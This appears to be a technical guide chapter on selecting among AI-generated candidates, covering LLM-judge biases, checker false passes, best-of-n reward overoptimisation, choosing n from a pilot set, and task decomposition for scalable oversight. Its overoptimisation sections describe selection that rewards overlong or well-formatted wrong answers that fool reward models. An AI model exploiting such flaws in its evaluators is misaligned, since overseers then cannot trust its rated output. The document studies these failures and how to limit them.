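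The co-scientist ranks hypotheses with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The predicted chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are their ratings. This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. A hypothesis with a 200-point lead is predicted to win 76 per cent of the time. After each match the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was unexpected. No hypothesis is eliminated and new ones can join at any time, which suits a system that keeps revising its ideas.

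The experts can reject a bad hypothesis near the top of the list, but they will probably never see a good one near the bottom. An operator can check for this by mixing a few low-ranked hypotheses into the set that experts read, without showing the ranks.

### Order effects

Many judges favour a candidate because of where it appears in the prompt. Guan and Du found that when GPT-5-mini compared GPT-5.2's solutions to one set of competition problems, it preferred the first solution only 35 per cent of the time, but when the solutions came from Qwen3-8B, a much weaker model, it preferred the first 68 per cent of the time. A fixed correction for position would therefore make one of these cases worse.

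The precaution that takes the least compute is to randomise the order. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes a programming-contest system in which each solution appears first in about half of its matches, so no solution has a lasting advantage, though position can still decide individual matches. Guan and Du instead ask the model about each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons. They keep the verdict if the two answers agree and choose at random if they don't.

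Swapping the order stops position from deciding the match, but it doesn't show which candidate is better. If a judge picks the first candidate 35 per cent of the time over both orders of every pair, its verdict must change with the order in at least 30 per cent of pairs, and those pairs end in a coin toss. *PsychePass* (2026), which compares long simulated therapy sessions, reports that swapping was not enough in pilot tests. It cut both sessions into stages and alternated the stages within one prompt, which reduced the bias to a negligible level.

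### Judges that make the same mistakes

Earlier studies had found that judges favour their own text, so leaderboards often leave the judge out of the ranking. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested whether this is enough. Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to exam questions as right or wrong, without seeing the answer key. Every model also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, so that the researchers could measure its real accuracy and how closely its mistakes matched each judge's.

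Measuring similarity requires a correction for chance. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions even if their errors are independent. If the observed figure is 91 per cent, the corrected similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by using the probabilities that models gave to each option and by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

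All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves. After the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as right, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51 per cent against 41. The study is correlational, so it doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks.

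Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the tests were multiple-choice, so the trend may not hold for current models or longer tasks. If it does, panels of judges will help less than their size suggests. When the errors of k judges have a pairwise correlation of ρ, averaging their scores leaves a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)/k of one judge's error variance. At ρ = 0.5, averaging five judges leaves 60 per cent of that variance, and adding more judges cannot reduce it below 50 per cent.

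Suppose a model treats every fourth year as a leap year, and an operator asks it for 16 programs that count the days between two dates. Fourteen use the wrong rule, and two correctly treat 1900 as an ordinary year. A judge that uses the same wrong rule will catch typing errors and crashes, and may look excellent in a spot check of ordinary programs. But it will reject the two correct programs as faulty, so the operator would do better by picking at random. On tasks where the shared rule is correct, most candidates won't have this problem anyway.

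In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026), a model made 128 attempts at a problem that asked for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. Forty-five attempts gave the right answer, 1/576, and 67 gave 576 because the model assumed without reason that the numbers were greater than 1. When the same model graded one of these wrong attempts without seeing any others, it gave full marks in 19 of 20 trials, but when it graded the attempt alongside three others chosen at random, it gave 1 or 2 out of 10 in 17 of 20 trials. In the example the paper prints, a different answer in the group led the model to check the assumption, which can only happen if at least one candidate avoids the mistake.

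Buvanesh and colleagues also measured how much repetition helps. For a pair of candidates, let e be the probability that the judge's final scores put the incorrect one ahead. Then

e = e² + e(1 − e),

where the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance, which measures inconsistency. The variance disappears when the judge is always right, but also when it is always wrong. With more repetition the variance kept falling while the bias levelled off, and by their extrapolation bias would eventually make up 91 to 99 per cent of the error. The problem isn't confined to small models. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among eight of its own attempts at computer tasks, accuracy levelled off 9 points below coverage.

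A different judge can reduce the bias. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3.5-4B's solutions in place of Qwen3.5-4B itself, accuracy rose from 57 to 72 per cent on programming and from 68 to 75 per cent on mathematics. But a larger Qwen model also did better than the original judge, so some of the gain probably came from greater ability rather than the change of model family. Gemma-4-E4B, from another family, had about the same bias as the original judge on programming. The two disagreed on 14 per cent of pairs, and Gemma was right on slightly more than half of those. Switching to Gemma would improve accuracy little, but the disagreements show which pairs need a closer look.

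*Reconstruction* (2026) uses this separation in a tournament of research hypotheses from four models. The two models whose hypotheses are in a match can't judge it, and the other two each vote twice, once with the hypotheses in each order. Critiques can also help, but Elasky and colleagues found a benefit in only three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

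### Referring close votes to people

People can handle the matches that a judge finds hard. In the earlier example with five independent votes and a judge that is right 70 per cent of the time, the margin shows how far to trust the result:

| Vote | Share of matches | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 99% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 93% |
| 3–2 | 44% | 70% |

A 3–2 vote is no more reliable than a single comparison. If people decided the matches with 3–2 votes and were right 83 per cent of the time, accuracy per match would rise from 84 to 89 per cent. But they would have to decide nearly half of the matches between correct and incorrect candidates, as well as many close votes between equally good ones. Referring close votes to people only in the last round or two would take less of their time.

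The evidence for this precaution is indirect. Guan and Du found that narrow votes were one of two common reasons their system passed over a correct answer, but they did not test sending those matches to people. Sending only narrow votes to people also misses errors that the judges share. In the leap-year example, all five votes would go to the wrong program, so nobody would look at the match. People therefore also need to check a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

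## Setting the number of candidates when the chooser is imperfect

Drawing more candidates helps less when the chooser makes mistakes, and how much less depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a reward model's scores and the true quality of candidates follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. Measured in standard deviations, quality is then half the score plus a remainder unrelated to the score. Picking the highest score doesn't raise the remainder on average, so the expected gain is half of what a perfect chooser would get. With 64 candidates, the expected gain is 0.5 × 2.34, or 1.17 standard deviations, which is about what a perfect chooser would get from five candidates.

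Improving this chooser helps more than drawing more candidates. At n = 64, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.23 standard deviations, about twice as much as going to 128 candidates. A gain of 1.5 standard deviations would take more than 400 candidates with this reward model and about ten with a perfect chooser.

Suppose that 5 per cent of candidates are correct, and that a checker, such as a set of software tests, passes every correct candidate and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. It then passes 50 correct candidates and 95 wrong ones out of every 1,000. A candidate that passes has a 34 per cent chance of being correct, however many candidates the operator draws.

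### The ceiling set by false passes

Let p be the share of correct candidates, and let the checker pass correct ones with probability h and wrong ones with probability f. Any one candidate passes with probability s = hp + f(1 − p). If the operator picks at random among the passed candidates, the pick is correct with probability

(hp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

The first factor is the share of passes that are correct, which does not depend on n. The second is the chance that at least one candidate passes, which approaches 1 as n grows. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and extends it to mixtures of models. The table applies the formula to the example, with h = 1 and p = 0.05.

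| n | Perfect checker (coverage) | Checker passes 1% of wrong candidates | Checker passes 10% of wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 18% | 16% |
| 16 | 56% | 53% | 32% |
| 64 | 96% | 82% | 34% |
| 256 | 100% | 84% | 34% |

With four candidates, the three checkers perform nearly the same, so a small trial can make a leaky checker look fine. Once a candidate has passed, further draws cannot raise the chance that the pick is correct, so the operator can stop. In simulations based on real programming problems, Iyengar found that stopping at the first pass gave about the same success rate and used 5 to 25 per cent less computation.

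The ceiling is lowest on hard tasks. The checker that passes 10 per cent of wrong candidates gives 91 per cent accuracy if half the candidates are correct, but 9 per cent if only one in a hundred is. A pass after many failures is therefore suspect, because the failures are evidence that the task is hard. Suppose the model solves half of the tasks 30 per cent of the time and never solves the other half. A pass on the first draw is correct 64 per cent of the time, but a first pass on the tenth draw is correct only 11 per cent. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) had human experts and judge models re-mark answers that had passed a checker. The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts a problem had needed, and the judge models underestimated that share.

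*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured the effect of checker errors by flipping a perfect checker's verdicts at random. A small model answered school maths problems correctly 21 per cent of the time in one attempt. Best-of-32 with the perfect checker reached 77 per cent, the highest score that coverage allowed. Accuracy fell to 53 per cent when 10 per cent of verdicts were flipped, and to 29 per cent when 30 per cent were flipped. A majority vote, which needs no checker, reached 46 per cent, so an operator whose checker is wrong 30 per cent of the time would do better to use a majority vote. A checker that looked only at the format of the answer was no better than picking at random.

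Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, is often much higher than the accuracy of the chosen answers. Brown and colleagues found that majority voting and reward-model selection both levelled off before 100 samples while coverage kept rising. In Iyengar's data on competition maths, majority-vote accuracy stayed near 43 per cent while coverage reached 98 per cent.

### When more candidates make the result worse

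In these examples, extra candidates stop helping but never do harm. Overoptimisation is worse when true quality falls as n grows, which happens only if errors matter more as scores rise. An imperfect score can be harmless. As Wahi points out, a score that is too high by the same amount for every candidate leaves their order unchanged.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) separates two sources of error. The first is noise, as in the example with a correlation of 0.5. Some of the selection favors candidates whose errors happen to raise their scores, but if quality and noise are normal and independent, a higher score still means higher expected quality. The second is a pattern that holds for ordinary outputs but fails for extreme ones. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra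 length stops helping, and best-of-n with a large n finds those overlong answers.

To measure the combined effect, Gao and colleagues needed far more labels than they could buy from people. They used a large reward model as the source of gold labels, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and selected with the smaller ones. For best-of-n, the true reward relative to a random pick followed

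true reward = d(a − b·d), where d = √KL,

and KL is the divergence of best-of-n from the original model, ln n − (n−1)/n. The constant a is the initial rate of gain and b measures how quickly errors take over. Both depend on the reward model. The slope of the curve is a − 2b·d, which is zero at d = a/(2b), so true reward peaks there at a²/(4b). Beyond d = a/b, the selected answer is worse than a random one.

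Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. The gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 148 candidates. Sixteen candidates give a gain of 0.90, while 1,000 give 0.95 and 60,000 give 0.66. Because the curve is flat near its peak, stopping well short of it loses little quality and saves most of the computation. At half the peak's value of d, selection gives three quarters of the maximum gain, which here takes about six candidates.

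Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of b. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and repeating the same comparisons four times during training did not help. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

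Reinforcement learning followed a different formula and, as in the 2020 summarisation project, needed much more KL divergence for the same effect, so a KL limit that is safe for one method cannot be applied to the other. The experiments also leave out the error that arises when human labellers prefer answers their employer would not want, because the gold labels came from a model whose preferences were the target by definition.

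### How labels limit the gain

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of labels. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the achievable gain grows as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget in nats.

Their model has a large stock of possible answers whose qualities are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. Labellers compare M pairs, chosen without knowledge of quality, and the operator then uses the results to pick an answer that suits the prompt. Whether the labels are exact or follow the Bradley-Terry model, the expected gain is at most

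σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K holds regardless of the labels, because moving the distribution of picks K nats away from a baseline that ignores quality gains at most σ√(2K). The argument is nearly the same as the one that bounded a perfect chooser's gain. The part with M comes from counting the answers that were compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the labels carry no information about the rest, so choosing one of the rest gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the compared answers suit the prompt, and even someone who knew the exact quality of those answers could gain no more than the best of that many normal draws.

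An operator can get close to this limit by taking √(2M) answers and comparing each with every other, which uses at most M comparisons. The results rank all of these answers, or nearly so if the labels are noisy, and about p√(2M) of them suit the prompt. The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so for large M this method reaches at least 1/√2, or about 71 per cent, of the upper bound.

The returns on buying labels shrink quickly. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the upper limit by 9 per cent if every answer suits every prompt, and by 20 per cent if one in a thousand does. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs a dollar or more, so the additional comparisons would cost at least $900,000. Extra labels are wasted if K is smaller than ln(pM), and extra candidates are wasted if K is larger. Each doubling of the number of candidates adds about 0.69 nats to K, and matching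 that increase takes twice as many labels according to the upper bound, or four times as many according to the paper's construction.

The formula predicts that gains level off but never fall as candidates are added, because the proof assumes a chooser that makes the best possible use of its labels, which a trained reward model may not do. Experiments tested the part about labels, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of gold labels, smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 of its choices, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. For the smallest reward model, √ln M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 99.0 per cent for ln M and 57 per cent for M. With noisy labels, ln M fitted that model's results slightly better than √ln M. The evidence is therefore strong for steeply diminishing returns but weaker for the square root.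 Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the results concern adding prompts, not labelling the same ones more heavily.

### Why the highest scores decide the outcome

These formulas summarise a chooser in one or two constants. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start instead from the average true quality at each score rank. Let Q(u) be the average quality of candidates that outscore a share u of the model's outputs. Weighting Q(u) by the density of u for the best of n, which is n·u^(n−1) as before, gives the expected quality of the pick:

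V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du.

With 64 candidates, the chosen one comes from the top 1 per cent of scores nearly half the time. If Q(u) = u up to the 99th percentile, but everything above that is worthless, a random candidate has an average quality of 0.49, compared with 0.50 if nothing were wrong, so an ordinary spot check would miss the problem. The chosen candidate's average quality peaks at 0.81 with nine or ten candidates, then falls to 0.51 with 64 and 0.08 with 256.

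An extra candidate changes the pick only if it outscores all the earlier ones. The probability that n candidates all rank below u and the next one ranks above it is uⁿ(1 − u), which is largest at u = n/(n+1). Whether the 65th candidate helps or harms therefore depends mainly on whether quality is still rising around the top 1.5 per cent of scores, so V can turn down only if Q does. A fault that affects a smaller share of the top scores takes more candidates to detect. If only the top 0.01 per cent of scores were worthless in the example above, selection would improve up to about 100 candidates and then get worse. A curve that rises up to n = 32 may therefore still fall later.

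Whether Q starts to fall depends on how often the chooser makes very large errors. Suppose that half the candidates are good, with quality 1, and half are bad, with quality 0. Each candidate's score is its quality plus an independent error. A good candidate with score s has an error of s − 1, and a bad one has an error of s. The odds that a candidate with score s is good therefore equal the density of errors at s − 1 divided by the density at s.

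- For normal errors with standard deviation 1, this ratio is exp(s − ½). It grows without limit, so the highest scores almost always belong to good candidates.
- Laplace errors have density proportional to exp(−|x|). The ratio is e for every score above 1, so a higher score carries no further information and V levels off.
- For heavy-tailed errors, such as Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the density falls so slowly that the ratio returns to 1. An extreme score then indicates only that the chooser made an extreme error.

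The table gives the resulting chance that a candidate is good.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

In the last case, the best number of candidates is 11, and with enough candidates selection becomes no better than a random pick. Gui and colleagues calculated that the best number stays at 11 when these errors are three times as large, because it depends mainly on the shape of the tail.

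Normally distributed scoring errors are safe only if they are equally large for good and bad candidates. If scores vary more for bad candidates, the most extreme scores come from bad ones. In one simulation of this, the quality of the chosen candidate peaked at four candidates and ended up worse than that of a random pick. In another, quality fell at large n even though the chooser's overall ranking accuracy was 83 per cent.

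### How often this happens

Gui and colleagues looked for drops in accuracy as the number of candidates grew, testing 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five sets of tasks with checkable answers, with 32 answers per prompt. In six combinations, all involving the same set of Python programming tasks, the four top-scoring answers were worse on average than a randomly chosen one. Only one combination showed a statistically supported rise and then a fall, with accuracy peaking at two candidates and 5.9 points lower at 32. In three others, accuracy fell from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points. The top-scoring wrong programs tended to be longer than other wrong programs and were more likely to parse, define the required function and document it.

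The six failing reward models ranked programs poorly in general, with accuracy between 39 and 54 per cent, where 50 is chance. A standard accuracy test would therefore have identified them. Across all 65 combinations, ranking accuracy and a measure based on the top scores were about equally good at predicting where a cap on n would help, with no significant difference between them.

In a second test, four reward models scored 256 answers to each problem in two maths benchmarks. None showed a statistically significant fall in performance when they scored the question and answer together. One model's performance fell by 6 points when it received only the answer, formatted as a user message. Its performance did not fall significantly when the researchers hid the question but kept the normal chat format, so the unusual format may explain the failure.

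Yu and colleagues report much worse results. When they selected among up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3 per cent to 71.5 on school maths, and from 17.3 per cent to 1.7 on a varied set of hard reasoning questions. They mainly used an older reward model, but they also saw falls on school maths with two newer ones, including one that showed no significant fall in Gui and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark. The two studies used different generators, which can matter a great deal. On the programming tasks, the reward model with the clear rise and fall favoured correct programs from one generator and wrong programs from another. Any safe number of candidates therefore applies only to a particular pairing of generator and chooser.

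### Remedies

| Remedy | What it needs beforehand | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on n | Gold labels on a pilot set | Lower, with fewer candidates |
| Soft selection | Gold labels to set its strength | Unchanged |
| Ensemble | Several choosers that make different errors | More scoring for each added chooser |
| Pessimistic scoring | Typical outputs and access to the reward model's internal representations | Roughly double the scoring |

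Soft selection keeps all n candidates and picks one at random, giving higher-ranked candidates a higher probability, for example proportional to exp(λu). At λ = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches best-of-n. Gui and colleagues compared soft selection with a cap, tuning each on half of the prompts and testing it on the rest. Over all 65 combinations, the cap improved on best-of-32 by 0.85 points, and soft selection improved on it by 0.68. In the six bad combinations, both gained about 9 points. The two perform alike, but the cap is preferable because it also saves generations. The limit set by labels applies to soft selection too, since Aouad and colleagues found the same relation to M when they used a similar rule.

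An ensemble combines several choosers in the hope that their errors cancel. Iyengar tested two versions on public data. The first took a majority of nine verdicts on each answer, each from a judge drawn at random from eight, and was compared with a single such verdict. On graduate-level science questions, using nine verdicts raised accuracy by 4.8 points at n = 64. On competition maths it changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points, because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. The second version pooled the scores of many judges and reward models into one number. On the maths problems its accuracy was 86 to 93 per cent, against about 81 for the judges' votes, but on science it was only 43 per cent, lower than with a single verdict. An ensemble therefore needs testing on each type of task.

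Pessimistic scoring subtracts a penalty from the scores of unusual candidates, on the grounds that a reward model is least reliable on outputs unlike its training data. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. A new answer is probably unusual if the network predicts its representation poorly, so the penalty is proportional to the squared prediction error. Training the network requires no quality labels, although choosing the size of the penalty may require them. The table shows accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

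| Selection by | School maths | Competition maths | Hard reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

The first figure in the top row is the result with a perfectly chosen cap. The combined score beat it on all three benchmarks, though only slightly on the last two. On those two, the penalty alone did even better, which suggests that adding the reward model's scores made the choices worse. The penalty may have worked partly because it favored answers in the required format. In one example from the paper, the answer it demoted was wrong and also lacked that format. For open-ended work, favoring familiar answers could mean rejecting the rare excellent candidate that justified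 drawing so many.

### Choosing n from a pilot set

An operator can measure V(n) directly with a modest set of gold labels.

1. Take a random sample of real tasks, perhaps 100, and draw m candidates for each from the generator that will do the work. The pilot can only test values of n up to m, so 32 candidates allow any n from 1 to 32.

2. Have the chooser score every candidate, and rank the candidates within each task from lowest to highest.

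3. Get gold labels without showing the scores to whoever provides them. Labelling everything would take 3,200 verdicts. With 32 candidates, however, the pick comes from the top eight ranks 93 per cent of the time at n = 8 and more often at larger n. Labelling those eight and a random four of the others takes 1,200 verdicts, as long as the calculation gives those four the weight of all 24.

4. Average the true quality at each rank over the tasks, and call the result r_j for the j-th rank from the bottom. The expected quality of best-of-n is then

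 V(n) = Σ r_j × (j−1 choose n−1)/(m choose n), summed from j = n to m.

The weight on r_j is the probability that the highest-ranked of n candidates drawn from the m has rank j. For example, if m = 4 and the percentages of correct answers, from the lowest rank to the highest, are 20, 50, 80 and 60, then V is 52.5 per cent for n = 1, 65 per cent for n = 2 and n = 3, and 60 per cent for n = 4.

5. For a pass/fail checker, estimate p, h and f for each task, apply the formula for false passes, and average the results. Using a single average error rate for all tasks can mislead, because checkers often make different errors on easy and hard tasks. In Iyengar's data on science questions, this shortcut predicted a gain of 10.0 points from nine verdicts instead of one, when the real gain was 4.8.

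6. Choose n on half of the tasks and check it on the other half. Compare values of n on the same tasks, since differences between tasks then cancel out. If several values are within the margin of error of the best, take the smallest.

7. Include n = 1 with no chooser among the options, and test how strict the checker should be at each n. On real software issues, a single attempt succeeded 32.5 per cent of the time, but only 25.1 per cent when a checker could reject it, because there was no second attempt to fall back on. Iyengar's planner used no checker for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one from four upwards.

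Iyengar's planner works on similar principles and usually uses 32 labelled attempts per task. On tasks it had not seen, at least one version came within 0.8 points of the best setting in every test, while every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short of it in at least one test. The planner's forecasts of the success rate were sometimes off by more than 10 points, but this did little harm because most of the error was common to all the settings it compared.

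The chosen n should not exceed m, the largest value tested in the pilot. If V is still rising at n = m, the operator can draw more candidates for the pilot or accept m as the limit.

The operator also has to repeat the pilot whenever the generator, the chooser or the mix of tasks changes. This matters more with a better generator, because its wrong answers are more convincing. On one set of programming problems, 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, passed the tests, compared with 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o on the same tests. Reward models with a fixed pass mark also tended to accept more wrong answers from a stronger generator, but resetting the mark for each generator removed the difference.

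## Splitting a task so that each choice is small

Choosing the right number of candidates doesn't help if judging even two of them takes too long. To choose between two summaries of a novel, a person first has to read the novel. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues found in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) that this takes more than 12 hours on average. Task decomposition replaces that choice with many smaller ones that each take a few minutes.

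### The procedure

1. Decompose. If the task is too large to do directly, ask for the answers to simpler subtasks that would help. Split those subtasks again until every remaining piece is small.
2. Answer the leaf tasks, which use the source material directly.
3. Compose upward. Combine the answers to each group of subtasks into an answer to the task above them, until the original task has an answer.
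4. Choose at single nodes. A node is any one task in the resulting tree. The model produces two or more candidates from that node's inputs, and the chooser compares them by looking only at those inputs.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, the task is to write a research report on climate change interventions. One subtask is to list the most promising interventions, which splits into smaller questions, such as how effective reducing food waste is. Their general procedure produces subtasks one at a time, so that later ones can depend on the answers to earlier ones.

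### Splitting the work or splitting the judging

Iterated amplification splits a question into smaller ones. In the version that Christiano and colleagues tested, an expert thinks of subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the model being trained, and combines the replies into an answer. The model then learns to give that answer by itself. Its first replies are random, so the expert can initially answer only the questions she could have answered alone. Once the model has learned to answer those, she can use its replies to answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns next.

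One of their test problems is to find where a number ends up after a fixed shuffle of the numbers 1 to 64 is repeated up to 64 times. Suppose the question is where 64 shuffles send the number 5. The expert can ask where 32 shuffles send it and, if the reply is 41, ask where 32 shuffles send 41. A model that has already learned to answer questions about 32 shuffles can answer both directly, so each round of training needs only one level of splitting. The finished model answers the original question without splitting it.

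On five problems of this kind, the method learned almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. A second model needed only tens of thousands of examples to learn to imitate how the expert split questions, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. But the "expert" was a hand-written program and every problem had a known solution, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can split real work in this way.

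Recursive reward modelling splits up the judging of an output but not its production. Leike and colleagues imagine training a model to write a fantasy novel. The model writes the entire book, and AI assistants then summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. People can train these assistants by ordinary reward modelling, because each job is narrower than writing a novel. If two candidate novels have 100,000 words each and four assistants write 500 words about each novel, the chooser reads 4,000 words instead of 200,000.

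The list of things to check has to be complete, because training can push any unchecked aspect in a bad direction. For example, if no assistant looks for plagiarism, a model that copies its best chapters from published novels will be rated highly. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose how to divide up the evaluation and another identify what the proposal misses.

The two methods overlap. Christiano and colleagues expected that in many applications the expert and her helpers would reward the model's answers instead of giving it answers to copy. Wu and colleagues describe their experiment as a form of both methods, since a summary of one part of a book is a piece of the work and also helps a person judge the higher-level summary built from it.

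### What a choice costs to read

Suppose a book has 100,000 words and every summary is a tenth as long as the text it covers.

| Level | Tasks | Words of input per task | Words per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Middle | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Top | 1 | 1,000 | 100 |

A person choosing between two summaries at any node reads 1,000 words of input and two 100-word summaries, or 1,200 words in all. Without the tree, she would have to read the book and two summaries of it, or 100,200 words, which is about 83 times as much.

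But judging all 111 nodes means reading about 133,000 words, which is more than the book itself. The total would exceed the book's length at any compression rate, because the leaf tasks alone cover the entire text. Splitting lets many people share the reading, but it doesn't reduce the total if people judge every node.

Judging only a sample of nodes saves time because those choices train one model, which then handles the remaining nodes. Ten thousand choices at single nodes, spread over many books, require reading 12 million words, which takes 800 hours at 250 words a minute. The same number of choices between summaries of whole books would require reading about a billion words, which would take about 67,000 hours.

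Comparing several candidates for the same node saves more reading. A labeller who compares three summaries in pairs reads 1,300 words for three choices, or about 430 words per choice. However, a person who judges the top summary sees only the ten summaries below it, so she cannot notice if all ten left out an important event.

### Summarising whole books, 2021

Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used models from the GPT-3 family, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. The training books were mostly fiction and averaged more than 100,000 words. The team chose fiction because they expected it to be the hardest kind of text to summarise.

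A fixed program split each book into passages of about 600 tokens, preferably at chapter breaks or other gaps in the text. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and continued in the same way with groups of up to eight. An average book had about 200 passages to summarise and 20 tasks at the next level, and most books had two more levels above that.

A passage from the middle of a book can be hard to understand alone, so the model was also given earlier summaries from the same level of the tree. For example, when it summarised pages 5 and 6, its input could include the summaries of pages 1 to 4. The team had tried including the earlier text itself, but this worked less well because so little of it fitted into the input.

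The team collected each comparison by running the best available model on everything below a chosen node, then drawing two summaries for that node from the model in training. A labeller picked the better summary based on coverage, accuracy and coherence. Labellers also favoured summaries that described themes instead of listing events, mainly at nodes higher in the tree. They judged each summary relative to its length, so a 200-token summary was held to a higher standard than a 100-token one. The team found that, with this adjustment, length had an insignificant effect on the quality ratings.

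As in the 2020 summarisation project, the comparisons trained a reward model for reinforcement learning. Each node counted as a separate task, so the reward for a summary depended only on that summary. A leaf summary was not rewarded for making the summary above it look better, or penalised for leaving out a detail that turned out to matter 200 pages later.

Training started at the leaves, because the input to every higher task is text the model has written. The team first used only the leaf tasks from the opening part of each book. When those summaries looked reasonable, they added the task that combined them, and later they used the whole tree. Starting at the top would have wasted the labellers' time, since they agreed with one another less often when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. More training on leaf tasks also generally improved the summaries one level up.

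For the final test, the team took the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in the training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's. This was the expensive kind of judgement that the tree avoids during training, and it shows how well the whole procedure worked:

- More than 5 per cent of the best large model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15 per cent scored 5. People's summaries sometimes got the same scores.
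- On average, the models' summaries were still much worse than people's. They often read like lists of events.
- The two labellers agreed nearly 80 per cent of the time about which of two model summaries was better.
- At the larger size, models trained on comparisons did significantly better than models that had only imitated human summaries.

Training on only the opening part of each book worked about as well as training on the whole tree. This is encouraging for anyone with a small budget, but it also means comparisons near the top of the tree, which are closest to what the operator wants, brought little benefit. The last large model trained on whole trees was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug.

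Comparisons were also about three times as fast to collect as demonstrations, which are summaries that labellers write for the model to imitate. For a leaf task, reading the passage took about 2.5 minutes, writing a summary took 4 minutes and comparing two summaries took 1.5 minutes. With the reading included, a demonstration took 6.5 minutes and a single comparison took 4. The larger saving came from having labellers make about three comparisons after each reading, which reduced the time per comparison to an estimated 2.3 minutes, and to 1.8 minutes in practice.

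Comparisons were also a better use of labels than more demonstrations, but only once the model had seen enough demonstrations. A smaller model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well on leaf tasks as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it did significantly better than a model trained on 20,000 demonstrations.

The team could also produce different candidates easily by moving the boundaries between passages, which changed the final summary considerably even at temperature zero.

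### What longer context windows have changed

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. In 2021 it was about 1,500 words, so the team had to split a book before a model could summarise it. Many novels now fit into a single prompt, but splitting still makes sense when a person has to judge the result, because people read no faster than they did in 2021.

Having more of the text available doesn't guarantee an accurate summary. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) describes merging summaries level by level as one of the most popular methods for very long documents, but reports that even the best models don't produce faithful summaries this way. In the paper's experiments, Llama 3.1 models received relevant passages from the source while they merged summaries. The results were more faithful than those of plain merging and better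 than simply asking the model for a summary.

A longer context window therefore helps most at the higher nodes. Wu and colleagues wanted labellers and models to use the lower summaries as an aid and look up the original text when something was unclear, but the models' windows were too short. With a longer window, a judge model can check a doubtful claim near the top of the tree against the relevant chapter. A model could also summarise the whole book in one pass, and people could use the tree only to help them judge that summary. This would be recursive reward modelling.

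### Choosing among the steps of a solution

Some tasks divide naturally into steps. In a long calculation or proof, the operator can have the chooser compare several versions of the next step, keep the best one, and continue from there.

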